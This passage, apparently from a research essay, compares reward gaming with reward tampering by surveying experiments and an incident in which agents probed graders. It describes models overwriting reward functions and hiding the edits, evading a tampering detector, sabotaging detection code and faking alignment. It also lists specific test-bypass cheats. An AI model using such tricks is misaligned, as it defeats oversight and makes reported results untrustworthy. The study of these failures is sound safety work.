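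The impossible tasks get no entry either, because they give nobody undeserved credit. But removing them might have prevented much of the cheating without any change to the grader. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%) before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A condition like this belongs in a note beside the entry, as a vulnerability does.

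#### What the agents were after

The two accounts differ on the motive for the attack. METR concludes that the agents seemed mainly interested in learning how the scorer worked, and less in stealing answers. OpenAI calls the search for solutions online a primary driver. Both may be right about different agents or stages. In either case the agents were trying to pass their tests, so the entry for aim stays the same.

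The evidence for "a stated task score" is fairly strong. Many agents already had a correct flag but kept going because they thought the grader required more, so a false belief about the grader seems to have shaped what they did. The rule requires evidence that changing an agent's belief about the score changes its behaviour. Nobody ran that experiment here, but few recorded cases come this close to meeting the requirement.

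The entry doesn't fit every agent. METR found that some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the others. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials for the group. One agent observed that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". The scheme covers only single agents pursuing a single score, so it has no entry for an agent that gives up its own score to help others with theirs.

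There is less evidence that the agents wanted reward for its own sake. Meinke argues that they must have been pursuing a high score, but that fits both agents that wanted reward itself and agents that only wanted to pass the test in front of them. OpenAI also found that attempts to locate hidden files and evaluation code became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. Some of what the agents did in July may therefore have been a habit. If so, the model would still need retraining after the developers repaired the grader and removed the impossible tasks.

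### What a reliability study would need

To find out whether the classification works for other people, at least two coders who had no part in designing it would have to apply it independently to the same cases. They would need more detail than a catalogue's one-sentence summaries, since it is hard to tell from Eurisko's entry how the program's authorship records affected its score. The case descriptions should leave out the repair, because it could steer the coders towards the link that somebody happened to change.

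The study would then need a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance. A common choice for two coders is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the proportion of cases on which the coders agree and pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two coders agree about the origin of 40 failures out of 50, so that pₒ is 0.80, and each marks 70% of the failures "already wrong". By chance they would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 of the cases. Kappa is then 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52, which is much less impressive than 80% agreement sounds.

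Correcting for chance agreement would matter here because the catalogue has few cases in which a system altered the reward process. If two coders each marked 90% of the failures "already wrong", they would agree on 82% by chance alone. Location, origin and aim would each need a separate agreement score, since coders might agree more often about which link was wrong than about the agent's aim. Cases with two entries would need a measure that gives partial credit when the coders agree on only one entry.

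Researchers would have to settle the rules that failed on the claw and on BrowseComp before coding began. The coders should then work on fresh cases, because rules revised to fit the claw can't be fairly tested on it.

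## Experiments on separate repairs and on spread between types

If gaming and tampering have different causes, a repair for one should leave the other in place. They may share a cause if a model that learns one then starts doing the other. Experiments published since 2020 bear on both points, although few were designed to compare the types.

### A reward made of movable blocks

Most simulators can't be used to study tampering, because nothing in the simulated world can affect the channel that carries the reward to the agent. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a platform without such a protected channel. Its main method stores a reward as the distance between two blocks in the same 3D room as the agent, which can push or throw them. Moving one block falsifies the reward briefly, while moving the other also falsifies every later reward. The blocks show the correct reward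 until something disturbs them, so the platform allows tampering but excludes badly chosen rewards.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, trained agents there to collect apples. Small apples were worth 1, and a large apple worth 10 lay behind a door that opened when the agent stood on a sensor. Taking the large apple ended the episode, so the best plan was to gather the small ones first. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent learned to move the blocks instead.

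Their remedy replaces the reward with approval, a supervisor's judgement of each action. The supervisor already takes later consequences into account, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead. The remedy also decouples the feedback from the action carried out. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other. Training then updates the policy using only the action it asked about.

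Suppose the agent spends half its time picking up an apple, which has an approval of 1, and half shoving a block, which has an approval of −1 but adds 10 to the displayed score. With ordinary feedback, the displayed score is 9 for shoving and 1 for the apple, so training favours shoving. With decoupled feedback, a question about the apple gets 11 if the agent is shoving the block at the time and 1 if it isn't, an average of 6. A question about shoving gets 9 or −1, an average of 4. The apple's average is higher by 2, which is the true difference in approval.

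| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came with approval. An agent that looks only one step ahead has no reason to walk over to the blocks, though it still moved them when its route to the apples passed close by. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. The last 6% is probably accidental, because the agent with the secure channel disturbed the blocks just as often and had nothing to gain from it. The approval figures are for a policy-gradient agent. With Q-learning, decoupling lowered tampering from 26% to 12%.

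The tampering penalty failed because the agent learned to evade the detector. The detector fired in 98% of episodes with a previously unseen, ordinary agent. An agent trained against the detector learned to shift each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The proof that decoupling works assumes that tampering shifts the answer to every question by the same amount. An action that persuades the supervisor to approve of that very action would break this assumption. Decoupling also passes on any mistake in the supervisor's judgement to the agent. If the supervisor thought that circling in a lagoon was good racing, the agent would learn to circle. Uesato and colleagues did not test this, because their simulated supervisor came from a network trained on the true reward. The claim that gaming would survive decoupling is therefore inferred from the design rather than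 measured, as it is for the theoretical remedies for tampering.

### Repairing access and checks separately

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) come closer to a direct comparison in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. They asked strong models to pass the automatic checks on 102 command-line tasks without doing the tasks. One repair moved the grading to a separate sandbox, which received only the agent's output files. The other used a weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to attack the checks repeatedly and patch each weakness it found. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which Claude Opus 5 cheated successfully.

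| Repair | No help | Given publicly known exploits | Given the checking code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate grading | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Repeated patching | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% |
| Both | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Each repair alone left many attacks working. Separate grading blocked most known exploits, while patching barely affected them. But separate grading made little difference to a model that could read the checking code and look for output that the checks would wrongly accept.

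The contrast was sharper on 53 tasks in speeding up programs for graphics chips. Separate grading, which included moving the timer out of the agent's reach, cut the success rate of GPT-5.6-Sol's unaided attacks from 85.5% to zero. When the model could read the checking code, its attacks still succeeded in 96.9% of attempts. Restricting access eliminated one group of attacks but barely affected another, as expected if tampering and gaming need different repairs.

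However, patching could change the agent's workspace as well as the checks, and separate grading did not always keep the agent's code out. In one task, the sandbox still received the whole project folder, so an agent could submit its own tests in place of the real ones. After a patch restricted the transfer, the attacking model disabled a helper function that the tests relied on. Zeng and colleagues also told the models to cheat and did no training with the repaired tasks, so their figures show which attacks remained possible but not which ones a model would learn.

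A failure can also survive the repair of another failure of the same type. In a task that required a virtual display, some agents installed empty packages with the right names, and others started a dummy process with the right name. Both tricks exploit checks that rely on names, but blocking one would not block the other. Separate grading is better evidence for a division between types because it stopped many different attacks at once.

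Thaman tested restricted access and stronger checks together. The combination reduced the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, an 87.7% relative reduction, without lowering task success, but this result doesn't show how much each part contributed. In one example that isolates access, OpenAI's o3 copied the answers to a log-analysis task from a metadata file meant for the grader, then solved the task honestly once the file was removed.

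### When a new reward moves the problem

Redesigning a reward can replace one fault with another. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a small Llama model against a reward model and added a penalty for long answers. The answers became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Training without the penalty left its confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the change.

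Lamparth and colleagues explain that features such as length and confidence tend to occur together, so when a designer stops rewarding one, training favors the other more strongly. They prove that no score computed on a fixed collection of answers can reliably distinguish a real repair from one that has moved the bias to another feature, so someone has to examine the answers the model gives after training on the new reward. They reviewed 30 published methods and found none with enough reported evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than moved.

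This complicates the repair test, because a failure that remains after a redesign may be an old one that the redesign didn't fix or a new one that it caused. The overconfident model was still gaming its reward, so moving from one bias to another does not turn gaming into tampering.

### From flattery to editing the reward

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on spread. The researchers trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game, each more serious than the last. It began by matching users' political views, went on to flattery, and later could earn reward by editing a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete. The final task, which they kept out of training, gave the model access to the code that computed its reward.

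Their three main counts measure different things:

- The trained model overwrote its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials.
- In 7 of those 45 trials, it also edited a test so that nobody would notice the change.
- A model that had not gone through the series never overwrote the function in 100,000 trials.

The first count is about one trial in 730. The figure of seven or eight in some later accounts is closer to the number of concealed edits than to the total.

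The comparison with the untrained model is good evidence that the earlier training carried over. It is less clear that gaming led to tampering, because editing a checklist already falsifies the information that determines the reward. Under the classification by location and origin, that stage is "measurement, made wrong", so the model had practised one kind of tampering before it had the chance to tamper with the reward function. Denison and colleagues also retrained the model to stop gaming the early tasks, which reduced tampering with the reward function but did not eliminate it.

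### Small cheats and new exploits

*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) used more than a thousand examples of cheating on small, harmless tasks. *confusion around the term reward hacking* quotes one in which the user asks for a haiku and says that the score depends on the syllables and the number of nature words. The answer just repeats "tree", "leaf" and a few similar words.

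After learning to imitate such answers, models cheated in new settings and preferred graders who knew less. When they could write their own reward functions, they wrote ones that gave them high rewards. This looks like spread from gaming towards tampering, because writing a generous reward function creates a fault rather than exploiting an existing one, as choosing a weak grader does. However, the models had permission to write the function. GPT-4.1 also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to scores, such as trying to avoid being shut down.

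EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* offers a finer test, using programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own faulty checker. Training on some of the exploits made OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models use others more often, whether or not the prompt asked them to hack. It made Qwen models use others more often only when the prompt asked them to hack. The Qwen models seem to have learned how to cheat without becoming much more inclined to do it.

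*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that first training a model to imitate answers that include hacks can lead to severe hacking during later reinforcement learning, and that the hacking extends to unfamiliar domains. It compares several remedies and recommends filtering hacks out of the imitated answers where feasible and otherwise penalising hacks in the reward.

### Reward hacking in production training

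Anthropic's study of November 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues), used programming tasks from the company's own training. The researchers told a model about ways to cheat, either in its prompt or through invented documents, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where the cheats worked. There were three main cheats:

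- The program returns an object that counts as equal to anything.
- The program exits with a success code before the tests run.
- The program changes the test software's report so that every test appears to pass.

Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved on tests unrelated to the programming tasks. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow behaviour produces broader bad behaviour. When users asked the model about its goals, half of its answers contained reasoning about pretending to be aligned. When the researchers had it work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

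The model's deliberate weakening of the detector resembles tampering because it made an evaluator less accurate, although that detector did not set the model's own reward. But the study can't show whether gaming leads to tampering, because its cheats include both. Using an object that equals anything exploits a weak comparison, while altering the test report is much closer to tampering.

### Permission to cheat

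One remedy in the study was inoculation prompting, which means telling a model during training that the unwanted behaviour is allowed or even requested. Models trained this way still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but their broader misalignment fell by 75% to 90%.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on models that learned by imitation. In one experiment, every training example was a program with the expected answer written into it. During training, the researchers included an instruction to write code that works only on the given test, and they removed it afterward. The trained model cheated less and solved more problems than one trained on the same programs without the instruction. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so changing the prompt between training and use does not by itself explain the effect.

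One explanation is that a model asked to cheat can produce the training answer by following instructions, so training puts less pressure on it to cheat unasked. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that elicited more of the bad behaviour before training generally gave better protection, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in the settings where they could measure this. The method can be sensitive to small changes in wording. In a test on sycophancy, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the prompt much less effective.

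The protection can also depend on the system prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4.1 models that were trained to write insecure code while instructed to be malicious. They still gave misaligned answers under some other system prompts, including a benign one.

Inoculation prompting changes the model but not the reward process, so weak tests and exposed files remain. It can separate cheating from other bad behaviour, but the production study inoculated against all three cheats together, so its result doesn't separate gaming from tampering.

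### Attempts to reproduce the results

In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the production study with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models consistently learned to hack, but the misalignment that followed was inconsistent. One small Olmo model framed a colleague for wrongdoing in 65% of trials after training, yet averaged only 12.8% across the misalignment tests. A larger Olmo model also became significantly more misaligned. When the prompt described the hacks, most models became more misaligned on the tests about framing a colleague and blocking a monitoring system, but the largest, GPT-OSS-120B, barely changed. Inoculation prompting had no clear benefit, and the highest rates on those two tests occurred with inoculation prompts. That comparison used one run for each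 prompt, so chance could explain some of the differences.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, had more success with Llama-3.3-70B, which they trained on 103 programming problems with wrong test cases, using several runs for each condition. Models that learned to hack became more misaligned, but those that hacked under an inoculation prompt were about as misaligned as models that never learned to hack. Training on problems with the loopholes closed also kept misalignment low. Either repairing the environment or changing what cheating meant in the prompt was therefore enough to stop the spread.

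Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model before it learned to hack, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model endorsed this view, even in debate. But after it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than a model not trained on the documents, with runs scoring 0.37 to 0.55 on their combined scale, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A model's stated opinion of reward hacking is evidently a poor predictor of how learning to hack will affect its other behavior.

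In another experiment, the documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. Models that read them and then learned to hack answered ethical questions that way more often. Learning to hack without the documents had no such effect.

### Does spread show a single mechanism?

Wang and colleagues suggest that a shortcut learned on one task can grow into a more general habit of pursuing whatever the evaluator rewards. Someone who thinks gaming and tampering are the same mechanism could build on this as follows:

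1. A model that had learned to game tasks sometimes overwrote its reward function, while a model without that training never did.
2. The training had never rewarded overwriting the function, so something more general must have carried over.
3. The simplest candidate is a disposition to get a high score by any available means.
4. A model with this disposition will game a weak evaluator and tamper with an unprotected one.
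5. Gaming and tampering are therefore a single mechanism.

The evidence that something carried over is good, despite the doubt about the checklist. But even if a common disposition produces both behaviours, the reward process may still have more than one fault. Retraining a model might end both its gaming and its tampering, though the weak tests and writable files would still be there for the next model, and each would need its own repair.

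The disposition in the 2024 experiment also can't have been very strong, because the trained model left its reward function alone in more than 99.8% of trials. A model with a strong disposition to raise its score by any means should have tampered much more often, unless it failed to detect the opportunity or other training suppressed the behavior. The tampering that remained after retraining suggests that the habits are partly separate even inside the model.

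The spread may also come from associations that a model has picked up from text. Jose and Stastny's documents about ethics show that a habit can carry over along such associations. Much of what people write about AI uses "reward hacking" for both gaming and tampering, so a model trained on it may connect the two. Learning one could then make the other more likely without any general drive for a high score. Nobody has tested this explanation against a common disposition in these experiments, but it would account for some of the same results.

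A cleaner experiment would train one group of models that could cheat only by exploiting a weak test, and another that could cheat only by editing the test file. Both groups would then face both opportunities, as would a control group trained on tasks with no loopholes. The habits would be separate if each kind of training raised only its own kind of cheating, while a common disposition would be much more plausible if each raised both kinds equally. Denison and colleagues tested only the path towards tampering with the reward function, so their results don't show whether a model trained to tamper would also game more.

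Models can game tests or tamper with files without having a disposition to do so. GenProg's evolutionary search produced both failures, although its programs had no habits to carry from one task to another. In a language model, a shared disposition could still make both failures more frequent. A developer who catches a model gaming its tests therefore has some reason to check which files the model can write to, as well as to improve the tests.
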